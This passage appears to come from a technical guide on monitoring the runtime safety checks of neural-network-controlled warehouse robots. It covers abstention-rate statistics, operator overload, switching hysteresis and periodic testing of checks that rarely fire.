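Once the robots are working, the company can compare its assumptions with what happens. If the gripper's check abstains on 30% of grasps, a robot making 200 grasps an hour will average 60 abstentions. If grasps are independent, it should reach 80 in fewer than one hour in 500. Several such hours in a row would point to a real change, such as new packaging, or to an attack. If the abstention rate exceeds 37.5%, the check costs more than it saves, even if every abstention is justified. The company can then retrain the network on the new packaging, accept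 a smaller certified radius, or restrict the check to expensive boxes.

The operator can become overloaded even if the check is working well. With five robots, the operator is busy for 40 minutes an hour at an abstention rate of 30% and for the whole hour at 45%. Requests arrive in bursts, so robots start to wait long before the rate reaches 45%. As Lorenz and colleagues point out, a fallback with limited resources has to sacrifice either integrity or availability. In the warehouse, this means that an overloaded operator either approves grip forces without looking properly or leaves robots idle. The company should therefore track how long robots wait and how often the operator accepts the network's proposal unchanged. An operator who accepts 99% of proposals within a second may have stopped checking them.

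Frequent switching between the network and the fallback is another warning sign. If the robot brakes whenever a shelf is less than 30 cm ahead and returns control to the network at 31 cm, it may stop and start repeatedly. Returning control only at 40 cm would prevent most of this switching.

A check that never fires is harder to interpret. Suppose the company expects the steering check to block a truly unsafe command once every 100 hours on average. The check would then go 300 hours without firing by chance only 5% of the time. The network may be better than expected, in which case the company could consider removing the check. But a software update may have disconnected the check, or it may be testing a property that the robot's real errors don't violate. The company can find out by feeding the check commands that it should block, with the robot's wheels off the ground. It needs to repeat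 this test regularly for the check that limits speed near people, because that check should almost never fire in normal operation but has to stay on anyway.
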